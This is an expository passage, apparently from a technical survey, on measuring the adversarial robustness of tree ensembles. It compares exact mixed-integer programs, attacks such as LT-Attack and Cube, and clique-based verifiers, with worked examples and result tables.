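*Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) says that such programs prove robustness if they find no adversarial example, but this holds only if the solver has finished. For this reason, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, treat a timeout as a third outcome, alongside "adversarial example found" and "none exists".

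Kantchelian and colleagues stopped the solver after an hour on their hardened boosted model. They had started it from an adversarial example that a fast attack had found, so each run had an upper bound on r* from the start. Reporting the solver's lower bound as well would have bracketed r* without extra computation.

### How loose the relaxation is on real models

A good relaxation lets the solver drop subproblems early. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes this point about neural networks, where tighter bounds on the neurons strengthen the relaxation and speed up pruning. The same reasoning applies to trees.

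Kantchelian and colleagues designed their program with this in mind. Many MILPs switch a constraint off by adding a very large constant to it, which tends to make the relaxation weak. Theirs avoids such constants, and they say that it produces "tight formulations" in practice. Chen and colleagues later solved the relaxation separately from the full program on boosted models. Their averages for L∞ look anything but tight:

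| Model | Exact r* | Relaxation | Time for r* | Time for relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.061 s | 0.026 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 23.0 s | 11.6 s |
| MNIST | 0.011 | 0.003 | 367 s | 332 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.014 | 0.003 | 1,150 s | 898 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 50 min |
| MNIST, robustly trained | 0.264 | 0.019 | 615 s | 515 s |
| HIGGS, robustly trained | 0.0084 | 0.00031 | 59 min | 54 min |

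MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST is a similar collection of clothing images, and HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 features. The last two rows are for models trained to withstand worst-case changes.

The two claims can both be true, since a formulation can be tighter than the alternatives and still be far from exact. But the relaxation is a poor verifier on its own. On MNIST, robust training increased the average r* 24-fold, from 0.011 to 0.264, while the relaxation's bound rose only about sixfold. On HIGGS, the robust model's exact minimum was three times the ordinary model's, but its relaxation bound was slightly lower, so comparing the two models by this bound alone would rank them in the wrong order.

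The relaxation was also slow to solve, taking 90% as long as the exact program on MNIST. This suggests that for some of these models, the size of the program adds more to the solving time than branching does. But the two times come from separate runs, and solvers can simplify a mixed-integer program in ways that they can't apply to its relaxation.

Other formulations may do better. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) compared several for the related problem of maximising a tree ensemble's output. With few features, one had a much tighter relaxation than an established formulation that uses the same variables, but this advantage shrank as the number of features grew. It would therefore help least on image models, which have hundreds of features.

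### What the 2016 experiments showed

Kantchelian and colleagues used this program in their comparison of seven models on handwritten 2s and 6s. The two tree ensembles were the least robust models in every norm. Each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. They trained on 11,876 images and tuned each model to minimise its error on the test set, because they wanted the best model of each family, not an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

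The boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4, and the random forest had 80 trees of depth up to 22. The other five models were two linear classifiers with different penalties on large weights (L1 and L2), a neural network with three hidden layers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a classifier built from two groups of 30 linear functions.

The support vector machine appeared the most robust. The neural network and the classifier built from linear functions performed about equally well. Among the linear classifiers, the one with an L1 penalty was much easier to fool, which Kantchelian and colleagues attribute to its large weights on a few pixels.

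Only some of these numbers are exact. Gurobi, a commercial solver, computed the minimum for the tree ensembles, the linear classifiers and the classifier built from linear functions. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had to rely on attacks, and a better attack could have found smaller changes. The trees' last place is therefore established against three of the other five models, and likely but unproved against the remaining two. The support vector machine's first place is unproved for the same reason.

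Two digits from one dataset are also a narrow basis for general claims about tree ensembles. Later results on the same pair of digits show that robustness depends heavily on training. Chen and colleagues' ordinary boosted model, which also had 1,000 trees of depth 4, had an average r* of 0.057 in L∞, while their robustly trained model averaged 0.313.

### How long an exact answer takes

Zhang and colleagues ran the program in 2020 with Gurobi and 20 threads, mostly on the models that Chen and colleagues had trained. The times below are averages per input for L∞. For datasets with more than two classes, the number of trees is per class.

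| Dataset | Trees | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.013 s | 0.010 s |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 6.60 s | 4.24 s |
| webspam | 100 | 27.5 s | 129 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 28.7 s | 177 s |
| MNIST | 200 | 375 s | 20 min |
| covtype | 80 | 10 min | 14 min |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 15 min | 74 min |
| HIGGS | 300 | 52 min | 73 min |

At 52 minutes per input, 500 test inputs would take 18 days. For the slowest cases with ordinary models, Zhang and colleagues averaged over only 50 inputs. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), which uses the program as its strongest attack, reports that it can take up to an hour to find one adversarial example and is therefore too slow for training on adversarial examples, which requires a great many.

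The number of trees does not predict these times well. The model for 2 against 6 has 1,000 trees but takes only half a minute, while the HIGGS model has 300 and takes most of an hour. Part of the difference comes from depth. Trees in the first model have depth 4 and at most 16 leaves each, while those in the HIGGS model have depth 8 and up to 256, so the HIGGS model can have almost five times as many leaves in total.

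Solving times can also differ widely between models of the same size. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver could not finish in a day on a hardened model with 1,000 trees of depth 6. Chen and colleagues needed 91.5 seconds per input for the robustly trained model for 2 against 6, which has the same number of trees and the same depth. The training methods, solver versions and machines all differed, so it is hard to say which of them explains the gap.

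The norm also affects solving time. For the ordinary MNIST model, the average was 375 seconds in L∞ but 32.5 seconds in L2, and for Fashion-MNIST it fell from 15 minutes to 49 seconds. L∞ is probably slower because it measures only the largest change, so many boxes are equally distant and the solver has little to guide its search. By contrast, L∞ is the easiest norm for methods designed for trees.

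In 2025, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* solved Kantchelian and colleagues' program for a fixed radius instead of the minimum, using the open-source solver SCIP on a single core. It found boosted models about ten times faster to verify than most random forests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, random forests were faster, taking 4.56 seconds for MNIST in L2 against 32.5 for the boosted model. The two studies used different models and norms and addressed different questions, so neither ordering is likely to hold in general.

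*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends the program to search for "glitches", places where a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output swing one way and back again. This version needs a copy of the variables for each of three nearby inputs. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, Gurobi found the largest glitch in 10 of 15 models. In the other five, it returned the largest glitch it had found by then, though a larger one may exist.

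They also compared Gurobi with Z3, a solver for logical formulas, on the simpler question of whether a given feature has a glitch above a set size. On one model, Gurobi averaged 0.78 seconds and Z3 took 1,149 seconds.

Shrinking the program before solving it also saves time. Cascioli and colleagues observed that the adversarial examples for a given model tend to change the same few features. In 10,000 examples each for MNIST and webspam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. Their method holds the rarely changed features at their original values and deletes every branch this makes unreachable, along with its variables. An adversarial example for the pruned model is also adversarial for the full model, so its distance is a valid upper bound on r*.

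If the pruned search finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, because changing one of the fixed features might still flip the prediction. The method can then fall back on the full program. Pruning made finding an adversarial example within a given radius 7.7 times faster on average, and up to 35 times faster, across Kantchelian and colleagues' program and the Veritas search. However, a minimum computed on the pruned model can be larger than r*, and only solving the full program can show whether it is.

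## How attacks find an upper bound

When the exact program is too slow, an attack can still quickly give a valid upper bound on r*. On the MNIST model for which the exact program took 375 seconds per input, Zhang and colleagues' attack took 0.24 seconds. How close the bound comes to r* depends on which altered inputs the attack can reach. Some attacks move along the decision boundary, some try random changes, and others search boxes, features or leaves.

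Anyone who has the trees can improve the result of any attack with little computation, by looking up the box that the adversarial example lies in and moving to the point of that box nearest the original input. In the three-tree model, the point (0.2, 0.9) is adversarial and lies at L∞ distance 0.4 from the input (0.5, 0.5). Its box has x1 at most 0.4 and x2 above 0.7, which is only 0.2 from the input. The attack still has to find the right box, which is the hard part.

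### Following the decision boundary

SignOPT and HopSkipJump use only the model's predicted label. Both start from an adversarial example and try to bring it closer to x0 while staying on the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes. They choose a direction by querying the model at many nearby points and estimating a gradient from the labels. Zhang and colleagues count 200 queries per step for SignOPT and 100 to 632 for HopSkipJump.

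This works poorly on trees because the boundary consists of flat pieces, each at a threshold of one feature. Suppose the attack has reached (0.5, 0.2) in the three-tree model. From the labels of nearby points, the attack can learn that the prediction depends on x2 there, but nothing about x1 or the leaf that tree C reaches above x2 = 0.7. If the queried points all fall in one box, their labels are identical, so the attack gets no direction from them.

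The boundary is also jagged. Zhang and colleagues show a small ensemble in which the path along the boundary from one adversarial corner to one closer to x0 first leads away from x0. An attack that accepts only improvements stops at the first corner, a local minimum that no small move improves on.

In the three-tree model, the adversarial inputs form three separate regions: the strip with x2 at most 0.2 and the two upper corners. Every input between them has a negative sum, so no path along the boundary connects them. An attack that starts in the strip and follows its edge therefore cannot find an upper bound below 0.3.

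On the ordinary MNIST model, the average L∞ distance was 0.195 for SignOPT and 0.117 for HopSkipJump, compared with 0.029 for Zhang and colleagues' attack. On a breast-cancer model with only four trees, both label-only attacks came within about 10% of Zhang and colleagues' result. This is consistent with the explanation that jagged boundaries hinder label-only attacks, since fewer trees give a less jagged boundary, but the datasets also differ in many other ways. Label-only attacks remain useful against a remote system that reveals only its labels, but developers measuring the robustness of their own model have no reason to limit themselves to labels.

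An attack gains little from the model's output scores if it uses them to estimate a gradient. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested ZOO, an attack of this kind, on tree ensembles. One model's robustness score under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928 after retraining on examples from Square Attack. The retraining made the model more robust to Square Attack, so the higher ZOO score before retraining mostly reflected ZOO's failure to find a direction. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), which proposes a defence for network intrusion detection, adds XGBoost and LightGBM models to its ensemble partly to defeat gradient-based attacks, but the attacks described below do not use gradients.

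### Random changes at a fixed radius

The Cube attack, introduced in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, searches within a chosen L∞ radius ε. In each round, it leaves each feature unchanged with probability one half, and otherwise moves it up or down by 2ε. It then brings every feature back to within ε of its original value. It keeps the new point only if the ensemble's summed score has moved towards the other class, so the attack requires the score as well as the label.

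At radius 0.25 in the three-tree model, Cube might first lower x1 to 0.25. The sum rises from −3 to −0.5, and Cube keeps the change even though the label stays the same. If a later round raises x2 to 0.75, the sum becomes +2 and the attack succeeds. The crude attack that changed one feature at a time failed at this radius because it discarded changes that raised the sum without flipping the label.

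Running Cube at several radii and keeping the smallest at which it succeeds gives an upper bound on r*. But Cube can only leave each feature at its original value or move it to an end of its allowed interval, so it misses some boxes at every radius. Suppose the only adversarial box requires x1 to rise by between 0.05 and 0.1 and x2 to rise by at least 0.2. A radius below 0.2 is too small for x2, and at a radius of 0.2 or more, Cube either leaves x1 unchanged or moves it too far.

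The paper considers such boxes unlikely when the radius is small. In its experiments, Cube and the verifier often gave nearly the same share of non-robust test inputs, which would not happen if Cube missed many examples. Zhang and colleagues found Cube less reliable for measuring distances. On the ordinary MNIST model, its average distance of 0.056 was almost twice that of their own attack, and on the ordinary breast-cancer model its average of 0.530 was worse than those of the label-only attacks. On the robustly trained MNIST model, Cube and their attack had almost equal averages, at 0.296 and 0.290. Cube therefore seems better suited to checking robust models at a set radius than to finding the smallest change on ordinary ones.

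### Boxes around training points

Yang and colleagues' region-based attack, which Zhang and colleagues call RBA-Appr, finds the boxes that contain training points of the opposite class and returns the one nearest to the input. It can't get stuck in a local minimum because it doesn't search step by step.

The attack's weakness is that it can examine at most one box per training point, which for MNIST means at most 60,000 of a vastly larger number. On the ordinary MNIST model, its average L∞ distance was 0.983, almost the full range of a pixel. This is probably because a box around an image of another digit tightly limits a great many pixels. Entering the box means satisfying all of these limits, and the L∞ distance is the largest change this requires in any one pixel.

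More training data does not necessarily help the attack. On HIGGS, which has 10.5 million training points, it took 55 seconds per input and its bounds averaged 0.099, while Zhang and colleagues' attack averaged 0.004 in 0.036 seconds. On the four-tree breast-cancer model, however, the first attack took less than a millisecond and averaged 0.247, compared with 0.235 for Zhang and colleagues' attack. It gives a reasonable first bound for a small model with few features.

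### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues developed a fast attack for L0, the number of changed features. It starts from x0 and, in each round, makes the single-feature change that moves the sum furthest towards the other class. It stops when the prediction flips.

Trying every possible value and running the whole ensemble each time would be slow. Instead, the attack walks down each tree once per round with a "symbolic" input that may differ from the current one in a single feature:

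1. At each node, it follows every branch that such an input could take, and abandons a branch if reaching it would require a second changed feature.
2. At each leaf, it records which feature has to change, the interval of values that leads there, and how much the tree's output changes.
3. It combines these records across all trees and picks the feature and interval with the largest total effect.

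The saving over brute force is at most a factor roughly equal to the number of trees, according to Kantchelian and colleagues' formulas. This is still large for a model with 1,000 trees, but it is not the exponential saving they describe.

In the three-tree model, the attack lowers x2 to 0.2 and stops at the L0 optimum. In L∞, the same point gives an upper bound of 0.3, while the minimum distance is 0.2, so an attack built for one norm can give a loose bound in another.

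The greedy choice can also fail in L0. If a tree has a high output only when two features are both large, changing either feature alone does not raise the sum, so the greedy rule gives no basis for making the first change. The published procedure has no stopping rule for this case.

Kantchelian and colleagues needed speed more than optimality because they were using attacks to harden a boosted model. Before adding each of 1,000 trees, they generated a new version of every training image with at most 28 pixels changed, which required more than 11 million attacks in total.

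### LT-Attack: changing one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues search the leaf tuples directly. Their Leaf Tuple attack, LT-Attack for short, always has an adversarial tuple in hand and tries to replace it with a closer one that differs in a single tree's leaf. It runs as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every feature of x0, and repeat until the model misclassifies the result. Then use a binary search along the line back to x0 to find a closer adversarial point.
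2. Look up the leaf tuple of this point and move to the nearest point of its box.
3. Find the trees whose own boxes have an edge at this nearest point. These are the trees that limit the current distance.
4. For each of these trees, hold the leaves of all the other trees fixed and intersect their boxes. Every other leaf of the tree whose box overlaps this intersection gives a valid new tuple.
5. Discard the new tuples that do not flip the prediction. If the closest of the rest is closer than the current tuple, move to it and return to step 3. Otherwise stop.
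6. Repeat from 20 random starts and return the closest adversarial example found.

Step 3 does not miss any improvements. If a new tuple is closer to x0, it must be closer in at least one feature, and the current box must stop short of x0's value in that feature. A leaf of some tree sets that edge of the box. The new tuple's box extends past the edge, so the new tuple must use a different leaf of that tree.

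This restriction leaves few tuples to examine at each step. In the HIGGS model, an average of only 13.5 of the 300 trees limited the distance, and each had about two other leaves to try. An average step examined 24 tuples, and the attack stopped after 107 steps. For MNIST, with 784 features and 400 trees, it examined 368 tuples per step and took 159 steps. Each tree has few other leaves to try because the boxes of the other trees intersect in a small region, and few of the tree's own thresholds cross that region.

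Checking each tuple also takes little computation. The attack replaces one leaf value in the old sum and updates the distance only for the features tested on the paths to the old and new leaves. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a whole step takes about as much computation as running the model once.

They compared this search with a narrower and a wider one. The narrower search moves the point just outside its current box in one feature. The wider one moves the point to the nearest position in any other leaf of any tree, and reruns the ensemble to see which leaves the other trees then reach. The average L2 distances and times per input were:

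| Model | One feature at a time | LT-Attack | Any leaf, other trees follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.229 in 0.07 s | 0.108 in 0.11 s | 0.081 in 2.37 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.181 in 0.06 s | 0.096 in 0.22 s | 0.080 in 3.93 s |
| HIGGS | 0.011 in 0.02 s | 0.009 in 0.03 s | 0.008 in 3.17 s |

LT-Attack gets most of the improvement with a small fraction of the wider search's computation. These runs left out a step that the full attack uses to escape local minima. When no leaf change helps, it tries up to 300 new points, each made by giving every feature a 10% chance of a random shift. If one of them is adversarial and closer, the search continues from there.

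Real models also contain identical thresholds in different trees, especially on images, where pixels have only 256 levels. Crossing a shared threshold changes several trees at once, so no valid tuple changes just one of them. The implementation therefore allows several trees to change in one step if they share the threshold being crossed. Many tuples are equally far away in L1 and L∞, so it breaks ties by L2 distance.

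### Three starts on the three-tree model

An attack that starts at (0.5, 0.1) reaches a local minimum. Trees A and B each output −1 there and tree C outputs +4, so the sum is +2. The point of the box nearest to the original input is (0.5, 0.2), at distance 0.3, and only tree C limits that distance. Switching to tree C's middle leaf would bring the sum to −3, and switching to its upper leaf would bring it to −0.5. Neither flips the original prediction, so the attack stops at 0.3.

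Reaching 0.2 from here would require changing tree C to its upper leaf and tree A or B to +1.5 at the same time. Changing tree A alone would keep the prediction flipped, with a sum of +4.5, but the distance would still be 0.3 because x2 would not have moved. LT-Attack accepts only changes that shorten the distance, so it never makes this one. In L2, the change would increase the distance from 0.3 to about 0.316.

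The attack reaches the optimum immediately when it starts from (0.2, 0.9). The starting box has trees A and C at +1.5. Its nearest point is at distance 0.2, and no change of leaf reduces that distance.

LT-Attack can cross a region that contains no adversarial inputs, which a boundary-following attack cannot do. For example, with a start at (0.9, 0.05), tree B contributes +1.5 and tree C +4, the ensemble's sum is +4.5, and the distance is 0.3. Moving tree C to its upper leaf lowers the sum to +2 and the distance to 0.2. This one step moves x2 from 0.2 to just above 0.7, across the strip where no input is adversarial.

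With starting points drawn as in step 1, about one start in eight ends at 0.3 in this model, so the chance that all 20 end there is negligible. In a model with hundreds of trees, most starts may end in a local minimum, and the attack can then only return the best of those it found. Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 40 starts. More starts can give smaller distances, but the running time grows in proportion to the number of starts.

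### What the convergence theorem guarantees

When LT-Attack stops, no single leaf change gives a closer adversarial tuple. Zhang and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result about the valid tuples that differ from the final one in a single leaf and are closer to x0, whether or not they flip the prediction. No valid combination of leaves drawn from these tuples is both adversarial and closer to x0 than the final tuple.

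The proof depends on the fact that the ensemble adds up its trees. Let the original sum be negative, so that adversarial tuples have positive sums, and suppose that a better combination C* did exist. It differs from the final tuple in one or more trees. Among those trees, pick the one whose change lowers the sum the least, or raises it the most, and make only that change. The resulting tuple has three properties:

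- It is valid and closer to x0, because its new leaf was collected from exactly this tuple.
- If the change does not lower the sum, the sum stays positive.
- If the change does lower the sum, then every other change in C* lowers it at least as much. The sum of C* is positive even after all of them, so it is also positive after this one alone.

LT-Attack would therefore have found a closer adversarial tuple and would not have stopped, which is a contradiction.

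The published proof has a gap where it picks the tree, because it takes the minimum over all K trees, including those whose leaves are the same in both tuples. Suppose the final sum is +2 and C* changes two of three trees, lowering the sum by 0.5 and 1. The third tree's reduction of 0 is the smallest, so the proof picks that tree. "Changing" it gives back the final tuple, so no contradiction follows. Taking the minimum only over trees whose leaves differ repairs the proof, and the theorem holds as stated.

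The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it does not cover the combination that reaches 0.2 in the three-tree model. At the local minimum, the collected leaves are the −1 leaves of trees A and B and the middle and upper leaves of tree C. Tree A's +1.5 leaf is missing because switching to it alone does not shorten the distance. In the combination that reaches 0.2, that switch raises the sum by 2.5, which offsets tree C's move from +4 to +1.5, and tree C's move shortens the distance.

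Shared thresholds weaken the guarantee further. If two trees have the same threshold at the edge of the box, changing the leaf of only one tree is invalid, so the leaves beyond that threshold may never enter the collection.

### How many trees would have to change together

Zhang and colleagues compared the tuple where LT-Attack stopped with the optimal tuple, using models they could solve exactly. They counted the trees whose leaves differed between the two and estimated how many would have to change in one step for the attack to reach the optimum.

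For the estimate, they put the differing trees in random order and switched them to their optimal leaves one after another. They counted a group of switches as one step once the tuple was valid, adversarial and closer than before. They noted the size of the largest group, repeated this for 200 orders and kept the smallest result. The medians over test inputs, without the random shifts, were:

| Model | Trees | Differ after the binary search | Differ when LT-Attack stops | Must change at once (estimate) |
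|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| webspam | 100 | 56 | 16 | 4 |
| covtype | 160 | 23 | 9 | 6 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 62 | 23 | 8 |
| MNIST | 400 | 115 | 33 | 7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 174 | 56 | 10 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 490 | 172 | 36 |

On the diabetes model, the attack ended at the optimal tuple for at least half of the inputs. On HIGGS, the typical result differed from the optimum in 23 of 300 trees. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a search that could change eight trees at once would probably reach the optimum for half of the inputs in about three more steps. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose eight trees out of 300, which is too many to try. The worst HIGGS input needed about 121 trees to change together.

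The estimate could be wrong in either direction. With only 200 random orders, it may miss a path made of smaller steps. It also does not show that a greedy search would choose the path it finds, since a different tuple might look better along the way.

A large difference in leaves can come with a small difference in distance. The HIGGS model has 300 trees but only 28 features, so a small move can cross many thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report a rounded average L∞ distance of 0.004 on this model for both LT-Attack and the exact program.

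### Attacking the same model many times

Developers often need adversarial examples for thousands of inputs to one model, to test or retrain it. Cascioli and colleagues designed their pruned search, which holds rarely changed features fixed, for this situation.

The method works through batches of 100 inputs to choose which features the attack may change. From the first batch, it finds the features that adversarial examples change most often. It keeps the top 5% and attacks the next batch, counting how often the search limited to those features misses an adversarial example that the full search finds. Unless a statistical test shows with 90% confidence that the miss rate is below 25%, the method raises the share of features to 10%, then 20%, 30% and finally 40%.

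The actual miss rates were much lower than the test required, at 7.5% on average and 17.1% at worst. The method kept 17% of the features on average. The experiments covered ten datasets and used XGBoost models, random forests and forests trained for robustness.

The "mixed" version fell back on the full search for about one input in ten. It was still about four times as fast as the full search on average, but the gain varied widely. For one robustly trained forest on Fashion-MNIST, the time for 10,000 inputs fell from 32 minutes to 1.6. For a random forest on the vehicle dataset, a third of the inputs needed the full search, and the mixed version was only 1.1 times as fast. The method gave no consistent benefit on datasets with fewer than 25 features.

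The verifier Veritas can also serve as an attack. It selects compatible leaves one tree at a time and searches for the most extreme output within a given radius. On four XGBoost models, Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster than LT-Attack and succeeded equally often. Attacking 10,000 MNIST inputs took 48 minutes with LT-Attack and 0.8 minutes with Veritas.

That comparison concerns finding any adversarial example within a set radius, whereas LT-Attack was designed to find a close one. Because Veritas searches for a confident misclassification, its MNIST examples look less like the original digits than those from the exact program. Getting a tight upper bound on r* from Veritas in this form would require rerunning it at smaller radii, which would reduce its advantage.

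The mixed version finds an adversarial example within the radius whenever the full search would, so it succeeds on the same share of inputs. But its distances can be too large, like those of the pruned search. Suppose its pruned search holds x1 fixed in the three-tree model. At radius 0.25, the pruned search finds nothing, and the full search then finds an example just beyond distance 0.2. At radius 0.35, the pruned search finds an example at distance 0.3 by lowering x2 to 0.2, and the mixed version returns it without looking for a closer one.

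## How verifiers derive a lower bound

A verifier can certify a radius ε without examining every input within it. If the sum at x0 is negative, robustness within ε depends only on v*, the largest sum that any input within ε of x0 can reach. If v* is negative, no input within ε flips the prediction.

Computing v* exactly is as hard as deciding whether an adversarial example exists, so verifiers compute an upper bound on v* that is easier to obtain. If this bound is negative, the verifier certifies ε. Otherwise, it returns "unknown".

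The overestimate comes from counting invalid leaf tuples. Excluding more of them gives a tighter bound but takes more computation. Chen and colleagues' method lets the user choose when to stop excluding them. On the ordinary HIGGS model, it took an average of 1.29 seconds per input to produce a lower bound, while the exact program took 68 minutes.

### Leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues represent the ensemble as a graph. Its nodes are the leaves whose boxes contain at least one input within ε of x0, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves of different trees. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two share an edge, so it contains at most one leaf from each tree, and at most K leaves in an ensemble of K trees.

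In the three-tree model at L∞ radius 0.2, x1 and x2 can each range from 0.3 to 0.7. Inputs in this range can reach both leaves of trees A and B, but only the middle leaf of tree C. Every two reachable leaves from different trees overlap except the +1.5 leaves of A and B, which require x1 to be at most 0.4 and above 0.6, respectively. The graph has three cliques of three nodes, with sums of −0.5, −3 and −0.5, so v*, the largest sum, is −0.5.

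This works because a clique of K leaves is always a valid tuple. An edge only guarantees that some input reaches both of its leaves, and each pair of leaves could have a different such input. For boxes, however, pairwise overlap is enough to guarantee a point common to all of them. Chen and colleagues prove it one feature at a time:

1. Each box has an interval for the feature, open at its lower end. Pick the interval with the highest lower end and call that end l.
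2. This interval overlaps each of the others, so every interval must end above l.
3. Every interval also starts at or below l, so all of them contain the values just above l.
4. Choose such a value for every feature. The resulting point lies in all the boxes.

In L∞, the region within ε of x0 is itself a box, so if K leaves overlap pairwise and each overlaps the region, some input in the region reaches all of them. The proof needs a small change because the region's intervals include both endpoints.

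The verifier can therefore list the cliques by adding one tree at a time. It stores each partial clique as a box, the intersection of its leaves' boxes, and compares that box with each leaf of the next tree. Whenever the two overlap, their intersection becomes the box of a larger clique. In the example, the leaves of trees A and B form four pairs, three of which overlap. The verifier then extends each of those three with the leaves of tree C that overlap it.

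An ensemble of K trees with n leaves each can have as many as n^K cliques, but a tighter limit applies when the number of features, d, is small. The trees have fewer than Kn thresholds, so they divide each feature into at most Kn intervals and the input space into at most (Kn)^d cells. For 100 trees with 8 leaves each and two features, the tighter limit is 640,000, while n^K is about 2 × 10^90. Chen and colleagues prove a limit of the same form and conclude that exact verification takes polynomial time when the number of features is fixed. The limit is of no practical use for MNIST, which has 784 features.

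### Three bounds on the largest sum

The fastest bound, the plain sum, ignores the edges and adds up the largest reachable leaf value of each tree. The crude verifier described earlier uses this bound. At radius 0.2 in the example, its total is +2 because it combines the incompatible +1.5 leaves of trees A and B. The largest radius it certifies is 0.1.

**The best path.** A tighter bound arranges the trees in a fixed order and uses only the edges between neighbouring trees. A path takes one leaf from each tree, and each leaf on it must overlap the next. Every clique of K leaves is also a path, so the largest sum over all paths is never below v*. Dynamic programming finds this sum without listing the paths. For each leaf i, it stores the best total of any path that ends there:

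d(i) = v(i) + max d(j), over the leaves j of the previous tree that overlap leaf i,

where v(i) is the leaf's value. The largest d in the last tree is the bound.

With the order A, B, C at radius 0.2, tree A's leaves start with totals of +1.5 and −1. Tree B's −1 leaf overlaps both, so its total uses the larger value and is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Tree B's +1.5 leaf overlaps only tree A's −1 leaf, so its total is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Tree C's middle leaf then lowers the total to −0.5, which certifies the radius.

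The same method fails with the order A, C, B. Tree C's middle leaf overlaps both leaves of tree A, so the highest total there is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. It also overlaps tree B's +1.5 leaf, which raises the total to +2. Trees A and B are no longer neighbours, so the method never checks whether their leaves overlap, and it certifies only 0.1.

**Merging trees.** For the third bound, the verifier divides the trees into groups of T, lists all cliques within each group and treats each clique as a leaf of one larger "virtual" tree. It can do this because a clique's leaves intersect in a box, and an ordinary leaf is also a box. The bound is the sum of the largest value from each group. The verifier can then merge the groups T at a time, and after L levels each group covers up to T^L of the original trees. Once all the trees are in one group, the bound equals v*.

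With T = 2 in the example, merging trees A and B gives three cliques with values of 0.5, −2 and 0.5. Adding tree C's −1 to the largest value gives −0.5, so one level of merging certifies a radius of 0.2. No method can certify a larger radius, because r* is 0.2. But merging A with C and leaving B alone gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and certifies only 0.1.

| Method | Overestimate of v* at radius 0.2 | Largest certified radius |
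|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +2 | 0.1 |
| Best path, order A, B, C | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Best path, order A, C, B | +2 | 0.1 |
| A merged with B | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| A merged with C | +2 | 0.1 |

Chen and colleagues' procedure groups the trees in their existing order. The example suggests that putting trees with conflicting thresholds next to each other could improve the bound without extra computation.

### What merging costs

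Merging soon requires a lot of computation. If two trees have 100 reachable leaves each, their group can have up to 10,000 cliques, and merging two such groups can give 100 million. Overlap tests remove many of these cliques, and a small radius removes some leaves before merging starts. But Devos and colleagues, who call the method MERGE, observe that each step is exponentially harder than the last and that the algorithm stalls after a few steps. They also point out that most of the work does not improve the bound, because the bound depends only on the best clique in each group, while merging has to list every clique.

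On a diabetes model with 20 trees, Chen and colleagues tried groups of two, three and four trees with up to six levels, and the bound converged to r* within a few levels. With groups of two, five levels merge all 20 trees. On models with hundreds of trees, they stopped after one to three levels.

The path bound also works on merged groups, where it uses the overlaps between neighbouring groups that the sum ignores. Chen and colleagues tested both on robustly trained models. The averages below are for L∞:

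| Model | Sum over groups | Trees per group | Best path over groups | Trees per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 0.032 in 4.84 s | 8 | 0.035 in 3.69 s | 4 |
| HIGGS | 0.0063 in 1.41 s | 4 | 0.0069 in 4.25 s | 4 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.032 in 0.58 s | 4 | 0.035 in 0.66 s | 4 |
| MNIST | 0.253 in 12.6 s | 4 | 0.264 in 7.74 s | 2 |
| webspam | 0.011 in 0.35 s | 2 | 0.011 in 1.26 s | 2 |

On covtype and MNIST, the path bound was better and faster because it needed groups only half as large. On webspam, it took more than three times as long for no visible gain. On the ordinary HIGGS model, it raised the average from 0.0022 to 0.0023 but increased the time from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. The time depends on how many pairs of cliques the verifier has to compare between neighbouring groups.

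### Searching for the largest certified radius

Each of the three bounds tests only one radius at a time, so the verifier has to try several radii to get as large a lower bound on r* as possible. It uses a binary search, which keeps one radius that it has certified and a larger one that it has not. Each step tests the midpoint and replaces one of the two radii with it, which halves the interval between them. This works because reducing the radius can only remove leaves from the graph, so a bound that certifies one radius also certifies every smaller one.

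Chen and colleagues use ten steps, which divide the width of the starting interval by 1,024. Suppose the search starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and the verifier merges trees A and B in the example. The verifier fails at 0.5 and 0.25, succeeds at 0.125 and 0.1875, and after ten steps has certified 0.1992 and failed at 0.2002. The search reports 0.1992, which is slightly below 0.2 but is a valid lower bound because the verifier has certified that radius.

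An error of up to 0.001 hardly matters for the robustly trained MNIST model, whose average bound is about 0.25, but it can be 9% of the ordinary MNIST model's average bound of 0.011. On the ordinary webspam model, r* averages only 0.00076, so a ten-step search from 0 to 1 would return 0 for many inputs. The search then needs more steps or a narrower starting interval. Each extra step halves the error but requires another run of the verifier.

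The last radius that the search failed to certify is not an upper bound on r* unless the verifier is complete. With the plain sum, the search ends with 0.0996 certified and 0.1006 not certified, although r* is 0.2. More steps would bring both numbers closer to 0.1 rather than to r*, because they reduce only the error of the search and not the error of the bound.

### Regions that are boxes, and regions that are not

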